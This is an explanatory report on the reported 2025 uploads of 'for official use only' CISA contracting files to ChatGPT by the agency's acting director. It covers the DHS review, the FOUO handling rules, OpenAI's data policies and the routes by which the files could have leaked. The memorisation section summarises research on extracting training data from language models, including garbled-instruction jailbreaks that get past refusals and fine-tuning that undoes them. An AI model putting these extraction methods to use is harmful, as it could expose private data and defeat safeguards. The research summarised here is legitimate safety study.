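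Some of the same articles also get the sensitivity of the files wrong. Da Costa's subheading and summary call them "classified", and Rude Vulture's headline calls them "confidential", which in government use is the lowest level of classification. The officials said none of the files were classified, as Rude Vulture's own article also reports. These errors are a reason to be more cautious about details that appear only in such articles.

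### Whether anyone acted on the alerts

Da Costa wrote that the uploads triggered warnings in August "that apparently nobody acted on immediately". The article gives no source for this claim. It also describes the DHS review, so the claim can only be about how quickly anyone responded.

Officials said that the alerts led to the review, TechRepublic reported, which contradicts any claim that nobody acted. SC Media, summarising TechCrunch, also described a DHS investigation into whether the uploads had harmed government security. Anyone who accepts the officials' word that there were alerts needs a reason to doubt that the review followed.

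There is little evidence that the response was slow. If the alerts came in the first week of August and the meetings with CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel took place later that month, the response took a few weeks at most, and possibly only a day. None of the accounts gives the date an analyst first opened an alert.

The claim could be true in a narrower sense. If the several alerts in one week came from separate uploads, the first alert did not stop the later uploads, and a reader might fairly call that a failure to act in time. But a single file can set off several alerts, and a delayed scan could have flagged several July uploads at once, after all of them were complete.

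## What did the DHS review examine, and who carried it out?

The DHS review examined whether the uploads had harmed government security or breached departmental policy, according to TechRepublic. Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala went over his uploads with senior DHS officials. His August meetings with two CISA officials appear to have been separate from the review.

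The published accounts contain little else about how the review worked. DHS has written rules on what staff must do after someone exposes an FOUO document, but the accounts don't show whether anyone followed them.

### Harm and policy

Whether an upload caused harm is a separate question from whether it broke a handling rule, and either can be true without the other. Grassley describes the review as an inquiry into possible exposures and does not mention policy. The claim that reviewers also looked at policy rests on TechRepublic's account, but it is plausible because DHS's rules call for examining both exposure and policy.

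The FOUO marking does not by itself establish that the uploads broke policy. Under DHS's 2004 directive, the holder of an FOUO document, in this case Gottumukkala, decides whether someone else has a need-to-know. The recipient must need the information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. There is only a weak argument that a chatbot working on a contract for a federal official was assisting in that way, because OpenAI received the files as a consumer service and not as a contractor that had agreed to DHS's handling rules. Staff who were unsure about a recipient also had to ask their supervisor or the document's originator.

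The directive lets a manager responsible for the originator remove the FOUO designation. The acting director may have had that power over documents his own staff had marked, but no account suggests that he used it.

### Mazzara and McCord

The accounts of Mazzara's and McCord's involvement may each rest on a single source. Rude Vulture attributes Mazzara's part to one official and McCord's to another, while TechRepublic attributes both to "officials". IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala* (2026) reports that both men attended the meeting with Gottumukkala and discussed whether any remedial action was necessary. TechRepublic and Rude Vulture describe the meeting separately from the two men's roles, so IBTimes UK may have merged two claims.

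IBTimes UK's wording also makes it sound as if Gottumukkala helped carry out the assessment. Investigators normally interview the person whose conduct they are examining without letting him help decide how much damage he did. Grassley, quoting Politico, wrote only that Gottumukkala "spoke with senior officials" to review what he had uploaded, which is consistent with an interview.

Reviewers could learn from an interview with the acting director what network logs could not show, such as why he used ChatGPT instead of DHSChat or whether he had opened the same account on a personal device. They would have needed to check his answers against the logs, and it is not publicly known whether they did.

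Mazzara did not respond to requests for comment, and TechRepublic reports that McCord could not be reached. Their jobs suggest that Mazzara, as general counsel, could judge whether the uploads broke policy or any promise of confidentiality to a contractor, and that McCord, as chief information officer, could obtain the logs.

McCord had also just tightened the department's rules on chatbots. CDO Magazine's *Homeland Security Restricts Employees from Using Commercial AI Systems* (2025) reported in early June that he had told the technology offices of DHS's agencies to begin restricting generative AI tools and had directed staff to internal alternatives. He had also withdrawn earlier guidance as outdated. CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer presumably received this instruction. The date of Gottumukkala's exception is not public, so it is unclear whether the office granted it before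 or after McCord's memo.

### The August meetings at CISA

Robert Costello, CISA's chief information officer, and Spencer Fisher, its chief counsel, discussed the handling of FOUO material with Gottumukkala in August. Both worked under him. These meetings are better supported than the one at DHS, since Rude Vulture cites four officials for them and two for the DHS meeting.

No account describes Costello or Fisher as assessing the harm. A conversation about proper handling sounds like a corrective briefing, but they may also have been gathering facts, or Gottumukkala may have asked for their advice. If these meetings came before DHS got involved, CISA may have been trying to deal with the matter itself.

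Costello's office had dealt with the request for ChatGPT, so he probably knew the terms of the exception and would have been a useful source for the review. But he would have been poorly placed to judge whether the exception was too loose, because such a finding would have reflected badly on his own office.

### Which rules applied in 2025

DHS issued Management Directive 11042 in May 2004 and replaced it with a revised version, 11042.1, in January 2005, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list *Department of Homeland Security Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy*. Secrecy News' *DHS* (2005) reported the change that drew the most attention: the department stopped requiring employees to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could see FOUO information. Unions had objected to the agreements, which allowed the government to inspect "at any time or place" to check compliance.

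The revised directive was probably still in force when Gottumukkala uploaded the files. In October 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another DHS agency, drafted its *Performance Work Statement* (2025) for a contract on finding people it wanted to arrest. The draft lists 11042.1 among the documents the contractor must comply with. In *Homeland Security Acquisition Regulation; Safeguarding of Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), DHS explained that it was still moving to CUI. Its older policies remained mandatory, and it would replace them once it had finished the new ones.

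However, DHS had reported its CUI policy complete by the end of fiscal 2024, so newer incident rules may have existed by the following summer. ICE could also have copied an old list into its draft. But the uploaded documents still carried the FOUO label, so the FOUO directive is the natural place to look for the rules that covered them.

The 2005 revision seems to have left the rules on incidents largely unchanged. According to TechRepublic's 2026 summary, DHS policy calls for an investigation into the "cause and effect" of an exposure and a decision on discipline. That is nearly the wording of the 2004 text, which the steps below follow.

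### What staff must do after an exposure

Any DHS employee or contractor who learns of an actual or suspected compromise of FOUO material must report it to the document's originator and the local security official immediately, and no later than the next working day. They must also report any incident involving a DHS computer system to the agency's computer security incident response centre. If the disclosure could lead to physical harm or compromise an operation, staff must alert DHS management without delay.

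The deadline runs from when a person becomes aware of the exposure, not from when software raises an alert. An analyst who opened an alert on Friday 8 August 2025 and realised that an FOUO file had left the network would have had until Monday 11 August. Contractors have much less time. According to the law firm Pillsbury, DHS's 2023 rule gives them eight hours to report incidents involving CUI, and one hour if the incident involves personal information.

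Notifying the originator is useful because the person or office that produced a document usually knows why it was marked, which parts are sensitive and whether any of it is already public. The originator also decides whether there will be an inquiry, because the directive calls for one only "at the request of the originator". The local security official, or another designee, then has to determine the cause and effect of the incident and whether to discipline the person responsible.

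That condition could matter a great deal here because the originator of a CISA contracting document might be a programme office inside CISA, whose staff would have had to request an inquiry into their own director. TechRepublic's summary omits the condition and describes the exposure itself as the trigger. DHS may have dropped the condition in 2005, or the summary may be imprecise.

The table sets the required steps beside the reported ones:

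| Step | What the 2004 text requires | What the accounts report |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the local security official | By the next working day | Automated alerts, but no report by a person |
| Report to the incident response centre | When a DHS computer system is involved | Nothing |
| Notice to the originator | By the next working day | Nothing |
| Warning to DHS management | Without delay, if people or operations are at risk | Senior DHS officials got involved, but not how they learned of it |
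| Inquiry into cause and effect | If the originator asks | A review of possible harm and policy violations, but no request from an originator |
| Decision on discipline | As part of the inquiry | No decision |

A blank in the last column is weak evidence that staff skipped a step. Notifying an originator takes a routine email, and the four officials who described the controversy to a reporter had little reason to mention it.

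Older records give some idea of how DHS handles ordinary exposures. DHS's *Incident Report* contains six partly redacted reports from its security operations centre, dated 2012 to 2014. In one case, a Border Patrol agent tried to forward his work email automatically to his personal Gmail account but entered the address of a civilian with a similar name. Staff found out when the civilian replied to a message. They planned to block the forwarding and referred the case to the agency's privacy office and the Joint Intake Center, which takes complaints of misconduct. The next month, the operations centre counted 771 rules forwarding email outside DHS and warned that they could expose For Official Use Only (FOUO) material, among other things.

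In another case, the Coast Guard had published a document with personal information about 1,000 people on its public website. Staff took the document down and asked for a cached copy to be removed. Mazzara and McCord might have considered a similar remedy, such as asking OpenAI to delete the uploaded files.

None of the six summaries mentions the department's general counsel or chief information officer. This suggests that DHS treated Gottumukkala's uploads as more than a routine incident, though six old reports are a small sample. His rank could explain this treatment as easily as the contents of the files.

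### Possible sanctions

The penalties for exposing FOUO material range from retraining or a formal warning to suspension or the loss of a security clearance, according to TechRepublic. The 2004 directive refers only to "administrative or disciplinary action" and directs supervisors to take whatever corrective action is appropriate, which would have given whoever decided on a penalty a lot of discretion. When the revised version came out, the American Federation of Government Employees complained in *DHS secrecy policy reversal a step forward says union* that the policy was still unclear about how the department would discipline violators.

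The Department of Energy's *HQFMSP Chapter 11 Incidents of Security Concern* (2020), a security manual for headquarters staff, normally calls only for retraining when an employee carries classified papers around the building without the required envelope. The response is more serious if the information was compromised or the employee had done it before. By that standard, a single mistaken upload under a valid exception would probably merit retraining. Further uploads after a warning would be much harder to excuse, but there is no report that anyone warned Gottumukkala between uploads.

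Losing a clearance would be the most damaging outcome for the head of a cybersecurity agency, who needs to read classified threat reports. A clearance depends on whether the government trusts the holder to follow its handling rules, so mishandling even unclassified material can count against them.

### How this differs from a formal damage assessment

Although the DHS review can be called a damage assessment, it had a different starting point from the formal process that agencies use after classified information is compromised. An official who classifies a document has to judge that its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and the level of classification reflects how badly. Reviewers in a formal assessment can start from that judgement and examine how much of the expected damage occurred. An FOUO marking provides no comparable starting point, so the DHS reviewers would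 have had to work out for themselves why the contents were sensitive.

The formal process is also more structured. The Department of Energy's *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023), a later edition of its manual, gives headquarters staff five days to categorise an incident. If they are still unsure, they must report it in the more serious category, Category A, until an inquiry is complete. Each Category A incident gets a tracking number, but a formal damage assessment is not automatic. The official managing security incidents consults the office that reported the incident and the department's security managers about whether it needs an assessment, notice to Congress or both. They base the decision on what the information was and how likely a compromise is.

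DHS has its own regulations on classified information, which it revised in the Federal Register (DHS, 2014). The FOUO rules are only an internal management directive, and their section on incidents doesn't mention damage assessments or notice to Congress, though other laws can require agencies to tell Congress about major cybersecurity incidents. The directive also didn't set a method for measuring harm or require a written report, so the review may have been anything from a full investigation to a few meetings.

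### Reviewing the head of an agency

The FOUO directive works badly when the person who exposed a document runs the agency. It assigns the inquiry to the local security official, whom the head of each DHS agency designates. At CISA, that official would have been investigating their own boss. The 2004 text has no separate procedure for this, but it allows an "other designee" to carry out the inquiry, a term broad enough to include someone from outside CISA.

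Moving the review up to DHS removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since neither Mazzara nor McCord worked for Gottumukkala, but the review was still not fully independent. Both men served under Kristi Noem, who had chosen Gottumukkala as deputy director and, as his superior, would probably have decided whether to discipline him. McCord was also judging how well his own restrictions on chatbots had worked. None of this shows that either man was biased, and their knowledge of the department's law and systems was a good reason to involve them.

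Other DHS officials could have handled the review. DHS's *Organization of the Office of the Chief Security Officer* (2019) places the chief security officer in the department's management branch, outside CISA. That office monitors whether DHS's agencies follow security policy, oversees the insider threat programme and conducts complex investigations into possible violations of law. It would have been an obvious choice, but the accounts don't mention it. It may have taken part without the officials saying so.

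The inspector general would have been even more independent, because the office reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In a precedent from January 2010, the office reported on a breach of Sensitive Security Information, a protected category of unclassified information, at the Transportation Security Administration, which is also part of DHS. The report is on the Federation of American Scientists' list, and a redacted version is public. There is no account of the inspector general examining Gottumukkala's uploads.

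## What harm could the uploads have caused?

The possible harm depends on what the files contained and who could have read them once they reached OpenAI. The contents aren't public, and the officials described the files only as contracting documents, which could be anything from a template to a bidder's sealed price. Access is easier to assess because OpenAI publishes its data policies and researchers have measured how much of their training data language models repeat.

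### What contracting files can hold

Each stage of a federal purchase produces its own documents. Agency staff first describe the work and estimate what it should cost. Companies then send proposals with their prices, labour rates and technical methods. Evaluators score the proposals and recommend a winner. After the award, the agency keeps the contract, the invoices and reviews of the contractor's performance.

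Some of these papers would do much more harm than others if exposed. A bidder who saw the government's cost estimate before the deadline could price just below it, and one who saw a rival's labour rates could undercut them. Most of that advantage disappears once the agency awards the contract, though the rates stay useful for the next competition. A template or a list of standard clauses would be of little use to a bidder, because the government publishes most of them.

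CISA's contracts could also be sensitive because the agency buys security services. The description of a contractor's work may name the products that defend a network, explain how its systems connect, or list weaknesses the contractor is supposed to fix. An attacker could use those details for as long as the systems stay in place.

The FOUO marking is compatible with all of this. But federal purchasing rules require a separate label, "Source Selection Information", on pages with sealed prices, evaluators' scores and similar material, and the published accounts don't mention one. An official complaining to a reporter would have had reason to bring it up, so the omission is evidence that the uploads didn't include the most commercially damaging material. That evidence is weak, because the rules protect most such information even when it is unmarked.

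### The laws that protect them

The Procurement Integrity Act forbids federal officials to knowingly disclose two kinds of information before the agency awards the contract. One is what bidders submit, such as cost data, labour rates and methods they have marked as proprietary. The other is source-selection information, which includes proposed prices, evaluation plans and rankings of bidders. An official who breaks this rule can face civil penalties whatever his purpose, but he can be imprisoned, for up to five years, only if he meant to trade the information for something of value or to give someone a competitive advantage. Nothing reported about Gottumukkala suggests either purpose.

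Whether a chatbot upload counts as knowing disclosure is debatable. The information does reach another company, OpenAI, which itself sells to the federal government. But an official who thinks of ChatGPT as software may not realise he is disclosing anything. Even if nobody faces a penalty, a contracting officer who learns of a possible violation must decide whether it affects the pending award, which can delay the purchase.

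The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets and other confidential business information they learned through their jobs. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and a convicted employee also loses the job. The law still applies after a contract is awarded, so it could cover a proposal for a contract the agency signed years ago. Neither law was written to protect details of CISA's own networks, which are covered mainly by the handling rules for FOUO material and CUI.

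TechRepublic and Grassley mention neither law, and no account has an official accusing Gottumukkala of breaking them.

### What OpenAI's terms allowed in mid-2025

OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), which also contains disclosures for US states, is dated 27 June 2025, shortly before the uploads. Under the policy, uploaded files count as user content, which OpenAI may use to train the models behind ChatGPT unless users opt out.

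*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six American developers that were in force in May 2025. At that time, OpenAI trained on consumer chats by default unless the user objected, said it might train on uploaded files, and kept chats indefinitely. It did not train on business customers' data by default. The "DHS controls" on Gottumukkala's access may have included switching training off.

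The date of any such change would matter. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out stops the company from training on *new* conversations. If the same rule applied in 2025, opting out in August would not have kept files uploaded in July out of training.

Deletion has limits too. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but it makes exceptions for legal and security needs, and for content that it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. De-identification protects the user's privacy better than it protects a government document, because a bidder's price is just as sensitive without the name of the official who uploaded it. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

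### OpenAI's staff and contractors

OpenAI's current guidance on consumer data allows authorised staff and outside service providers to read user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, or, unless the user has opted out, to improve models. The company says it logs all such access. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that OpenAI's 2025 policies also described human review of chats for training.

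This route matters only if someone selects the chat for review. A contracting document is unlikely to trigger an abuse investigation, so the chat would most likely be selected for model improvement. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT has more than 800 million active users, according to TechRepublic. If reviewers read 100,000 random conversations a week and each user had only one, any particular conversation would have a 1 in 8,000 chance of being read. The real numbers are unknown, but the chance that a reviewer would read one user's chats is probably small.

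If reviewers read the document, the harm would probably also be small, since they work under confidentiality obligations and would have little reason to recognise its value. They would still lack the need-to-know that DHS requires.

Outside companies can also receive chat data through a website's tracking code. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) audited 42 chatbot sites and found that 21 sent conversation titles to third-party trackers, while nine sent users' prompts word for word. A title alone could reveal that CISA was planning a purchase. The study came out more than a year after the uploads, and its totals don't show what ChatGPT's own site sent in the summer of 2025.

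### Legal demands and the preservation order

A federal court stopped OpenAI from deleting most consumer chats that summer. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the judge, Ona Wang, wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. The programmer Willison dates her order to 13 May 2025 in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, and notes that it covered even supposedly temporary chats.

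According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. If Gottumukkala used an ordinary account, the order almost certainly applied to his chats, whether he last opened ChatGPT in mid-July or in August.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the judge confirmed the change on 9 October. But OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 22 October, OpenAI said it was still storing "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". Only a small legal and security team could open it, and OpenAI said it would not give the data to the Times or the court "at this time".

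Engadget quotes the order as covering "output log data", which on a narrow reading means only ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI described the demand more broadly, saying it covered consumer content, including deleted chats. Even the narrow reading may not do much to protect the uploaded material, because a reply that summarised a contract would contain its main points.

So the order made OpenAI keep the documents for longer but didn't expose them to many more people. A copy would probably have remained under the legal hold even if Gottumukkala had deleted his chats on the day of the upload, or if DHS had asked OpenAI to delete them in August. OpenAI also says it can use held data only to meet its legal obligations, which rules out training on a chat kept solely because of the order.

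Other legal demands could also require OpenAI to hand over the chats. The June 2025 policy lets OpenAI disclose user data to government authorities and others when the law requires it. The person or agency making the demand would have to know about Gottumukkala's account or ask for a set of chats that happened to include his. None of the published reports describes such a demand.

### Breaches, stolen accounts and shared links

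A breach at OpenAI could expose whole documents and whatever Gottumukkala asked about them. In its policy, OpenAI promised "commercially reasonable" protection and warned that no transmission over the internet is fully secure. The best-known lapse in ChatGPT itself was a fairly minor one in March 2023, when OpenAI took the service offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. No public evidence connects a breach to the CISA files.

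An intruder could more simply have used a stolen password to log in as Gottumukkala. OpenAI says that file content used in a conversation remains accessible for as long as the conversation exists, so the intruder could have read it there or asked ChatGPT to repeat it. One student interviewed for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had this worry about lost login details. This would work only if the chats were still in the account and the intruder could get past any second login check.

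Foreign intelligence services would be more interested in the acting CISA director's ChatGPT account than in almost any other user's. Theft of his account is therefore more plausible than theft of an ordinary employee's, though there is no sign that it happened.

ChatGPT users can create links that let others read their conversations, and search engines have sometimes found links like these. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes how conversations with Google's Bard appeared in Google's search results in 2023 because of its sharing feature. At the end of July 2025, during the weeks in dispute at CISA, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after people found private ones in Google. A conversation could be listed only if the user created a link and then ticked a box, and no account suggests that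 Gottumukkala shared any chats.

### Can uploaded text turn up in other users' answers?

People often worry that ChatGPT will repeat one user's secrets to another. One student in the in-context privacy study thought sensitive details were "forever stored in the database", where any other user could retrieve them with targeted questions.

ChatGPT does not normally search one user's files to answer another's question, and OpenAI says that file content in a conversation is visible only to that user in that thread. Unless there was a bug, the uploaded text could appear in a stranger's answer only through training. OpenAI would have to include the chat in its training data, a model would have to memorise the text, and the stranger would have to enter a prompt that made the model reproduce it.

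A model could not have repeated the uploaded documents straight away, because they would first have had to reach it during training. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The risk therefore lies with later models, or with later updates to existing ones.

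### How memorisation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. This usually teaches the model general patterns, but it can also make one passage so probable that the model can reproduce it, which is called memorisation.

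The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage (about 38 words) a 99% chance, it will produce the whole passage about 61% of the time. At 90% per token, the figure drops to 0.5%, and at 50% it is about one in a quadrillion. A model can therefore predict a document's text fairly well and still almost never reproduce it word for word.

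Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish memorised text from extractable text. They compare a model's probability for a training passage with its probabilities for similar text that it cannot have seen, and count the passage as memorised if its probability is well above that baseline. When they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books, the threshold for a 50-token passage was as low as 10⁻²⁷, so a passage can count as memorised even if nobody could run the model often enough to see it. They argue that researchers should call text extractable only if it passes this test and would almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. For the CISA documents, the relevant measure is the chance of extraction.

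The comparison also shows false alarms. On Wikipedia text, an open model called OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of ten-token endings that were in its training data, but also 1.84% of endings that were not. About a quarter of the apparent leaks were therefore good guesses. In another experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed 1,000 memorised sequences from a model's training data and retrained it, and the new model could still complete a significant share of them. If ChatGPT produced a paragraph from one of Gottumukkala's contracts, an assessor would first have to check that it wasn't a standard clause.

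### The early experiments

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration by recovering hundreds of training sequences word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, using only the model's output. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these included rare and sensitive content, and that later work found more memorisation in larger models and for text that appears more often in the training data.

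Some of the GPT-2 strings came from a single document, which seems relevant to a contract uploaded once, although those documents typically repeated the string many times. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) explains that Carlini's group called text "k-eidetic" if a model could reproduce it and it appeared in at most *k* training examples. This definition counts documents, not repetitions within them, so a footer on every page of one contract is treated as appearing in one document.

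*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes how Milad Nasr and colleagues got training data out of ChatGPT by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, it drifted into other text, mostly nonsense, but a small fraction was copied training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that the attack produced training data 150 times as often as normal use did. The experiment showed that a public chatbot could leak its training data, but the attackers could not control which text came out.

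### Tests on production models, 2025 and 2026

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen specific published books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If it refused, they tried up to 10,000 slightly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. They then kept asking for more, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

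Their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel varied widely:

| Model | Garbled instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so this isn't a fair ranking. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the researchers included a novel first published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could get past the opening.

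Refusals can hide how much a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested models on 81 copyrighted books. Unmodified GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The researchers then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to turn plot summaries into full text. After that, GPT-4o and two other models, prompted only with plot descriptions, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of over 460 words. The researchers sampled 100 answers for each excerpt and used a service that OpenAI sells to customers.

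This is the best evidence for the common fear because the person asking didn't need the original text. Someone who knew roughly what a CISA contract was about might, in principle, do the same. It also means a refusal from ChatGPT would not prove that a document was absent from its weights.

But published books are a poor stand-in for an internal contract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised heavily. Of Liu and colleagues' 81 books, 80 were in large pirated collections that developers have used or are suspected of using for training, and popular books also appear online in quotations and extra copies. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of real novels, they recovered almost no long passages. They concluded that fine-tuning restores a model's access to text it had already memorised. Fine-tuning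 can't recover a contract that the model never memorised.

### A document seen once

Repetition in training matters most to whether a model can reproduce a private document. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models on invented documents, which could not have appeared anywhere else. The models learned to recite them after repeated passes over the same text, but could complete almost none of the invented documents left out of training. A model can therefore memorize even an obscure document, but these models had to see the text repeatedly.

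*Memory Dial* (2026) tested memorisation of text that occurred exactly once, using a training method with a setting designed to strengthen memorisation. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.6 improved the model's score on the endings of such passages from 3.42 to 2.94, where lower means better remembered. The effect was weaker than for repeated text. If the scores are averages per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, 2.94 corresponds to about a 5% chance for each correct token. At that rate, the chance of reciting a 50-token passage is about one in 10⁶⁴. A large commercial model would probably do better, but it would have to do enormously better for anyone to notice it reciting such a passage.

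Even a single exposure carries some risk. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) has a separate category for memorised sequences that appear no more than five times in the training data, so models do memorise some rare text. One upload may also have led to several exposures, since Gottumukkala could have uploaded the same file to several chats, and OpenAI could train on the same data more than once.

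The details that matter most in a contract are probably the hardest for a model to memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages that models learned in similar ways during fine-tuning, and found that memorised passages overlapped much more with the rest of the data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others. A bidder's price overlaps with other contracts far less than standard clauses do. The one exception to the paper's pattern was a smaller model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Office email is closer to government paperwork than mathematics is, so the pattern may not hold for contracts.

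The risk also depends on how OpenAI trains its models. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model family trained with selected tokens left out of the training signal, and reports no verbatim memorisation even of text that the models had seen 128 times. Developers who train on conversations often teach the model to produce only the chatbot's side, so it would learn ChatGPT's summary of a contract and not the contract itself. This protection is limited because a summary can contain details such as the price.

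Chat data has allegedly resurfaced in at least one case. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* notes that people accused the Korean chatbot Lee Luda of leaking addresses and bank details from the private messages used to train it. The case is a reason not to dismiss the risk, though those messages came from a messaging service and Lee Luda had few of the safeguards that OpenAI now describes.

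All these tests detect only exact or nearly exact copying, so they would miss a fact that a model learned and stated in other words. But a stranger who asked ChatGPT what a company bid for a CISA contract could not tell whether the answer was real, since the model can invent a plausible price. The chance that one of these uploads gave a competitor or a foreign government usable information in this way is very small, unless the same text entered the training data many times.

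### What an assessor would need to know

The routes differ in how much of a document they could expose as well as in how likely they are:

| Route | What would have to happen | What could get out | Record to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or contractors | Someone selects the chat for review | Part or all of a chat, to people bound by confidentiality | OpenAI's access log |
| Legal demand | A court or authority asks for data that includes the chat | Whole chats, probably under restrictions | OpenAI's legal records |
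| Breach or stolen account | An intruder gets in while the chat still exists | Whole documents | Login history and security logs |
| Shared link | The user creates a link and someone else opens it | The conversation, including any quoted text | The account's shared links |
| Training | A model memorises the text and a stranger draws it out | Fragments, most likely standard clauses | Training settings and OpenAI's data records |

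On the public evidence, a stolen account looks like the most serious of these risks, because it could expose everything at once to someone who wanted it. Review by OpenAI's staff may be somewhat more likely but would do less damage. The risk that a model trained on the uploads would reproduce them is among the least serious. These are rough judgements, and a few facts could change them. For example, if the acting director shared a link to even one of the chats, that would become the most serious risk.

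An assessor would first look at the files, mainly to learn whether the agency had awarded each contract by the date of the upload, whether the file contained a company's confidential data or described a live system, and how much of it was already public. If the files were templates, uploading them could not have done much harm by any route.

For any sensitive files, the assessor would first need to confirm that they reached OpenAI. The assessor would then need to find out which kind of account Gottumukkala used, whether its settings let OpenAI train on his chats at the time, and whether and when he deleted them. His account would show any shared links, and its login history might show a stranger's device. Only OpenAI could say whether a person had opened the chats or whether their text had gone into a training set.

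## What did the review conclude, and who has asked to see it?

The conclusions of the DHS review remain as unclear as they were in January 2026 accounts such as IBTimes UK's. As of 6 December 2026, neither DHS nor CISA had published findings, and no inspector general's report or reply to Congress about the uploads had become public. It is harder to rule out that records have been released, because an agency can send documents in response to a Freedom of Information Act request without announcing it.

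In September, Freestone was still writing that Gottumukkala had "reportedly" uploaded the files. The reviewers may have finished and kept their findings inside the department, settled the matter in a few meetings without writing a report, or never finished. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these possibilities.

Senator Grassley is the only official publicly known to have asked for a copy.

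### Grassley's eight questions

Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February 2026, nine days after Politico's article, and gave him until 19 February to answer eight questions. McCarthy had already spoken to some of them in her January statement for CISA:

| What Grassley asked | What CISA had said publicly |
|---|---|
| 1. Is each of Politico's allegations accurate? | He used ChatGPT, but last did so in mid-July 2025 |
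| 2. Why did he seek permission, and on what basis did he get it? | He had a temporary exception, as did some other employees; no reasons given |
| 3. What was the "short-term and limited" scope of his use, and what was the actual scope? | Only that the use was "short-term and limited" |
| 4. Did anyone give him guidance on that scope? | "DHS controls" were in place; no details |
| 5. Which documents did he upload? (copies and a list) | Nothing |
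| 6. What did the review find? (an unredacted copy, with findings) | Nothing |
| 7. Has anyone contacted OpenAI about removing the documents, and if not, why not? | Nothing |
| 8. Has he kept using public ChatGPT for official business, and does he plan to? | He last used it in mid-July 2025; nothing about his plans |

Grassley seems to have written his third question with McCarthy's statement in mind. He asked separately for the actual scope, which left open the possibility that Gottumukkala had gone beyond what CISA allowed.

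Asking Gottumukkala for the review was awkward because he was its subject and senior DHS officials were running it. He may never have had a copy, and if he did, DHS would presumably have wanted a say in whether he sent it to the Senate.

In his sixth question, Grassley also assumed that a written review existed, asking for "the review and associated findings". He defined "records" broadly, to include emails, calendar entries, meeting minutes and drafts, but used the word only in his second, third and fourth questions. If the reviewers never wrote a report, CISA could truthfully have said so even if DHS held extensive notes.

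Even if the answer to the seventh question had been "yes", the files might still have existed, because a court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chats. Contacting OpenAI would still have been worthwhile, because the company could have checked whether anyone had opened the files.

The "for official use only" (FOUO) marking probably wasn't much of an obstacle to answering. When Grassley (2025) wrote to CISA about an earlier incident, he attached a notice that DHS had given to members of Congress with the same marking, and he published it all on his website. CISA might have had other reasons to withhold the contracting documents, such as a company's confidential prices, and Grassley's habit of publishing what he receives may have made it more reluctant.

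### Has CISA replied?

No reply is public. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so missing the deadline carried no automatic penalty. DHS moved Gottumukkala out of CISA a week after the deadline, which left his successor, Nick Andersen, to deal with anything still outstanding.

On 11 June, Grassley (2026) wrote to Andersen about a different leak. He mentioned his February letter in one sentence, still referring to "allegations". He didn't say whether CISA had replied to that letter, and he didn't repeat its eight questions.

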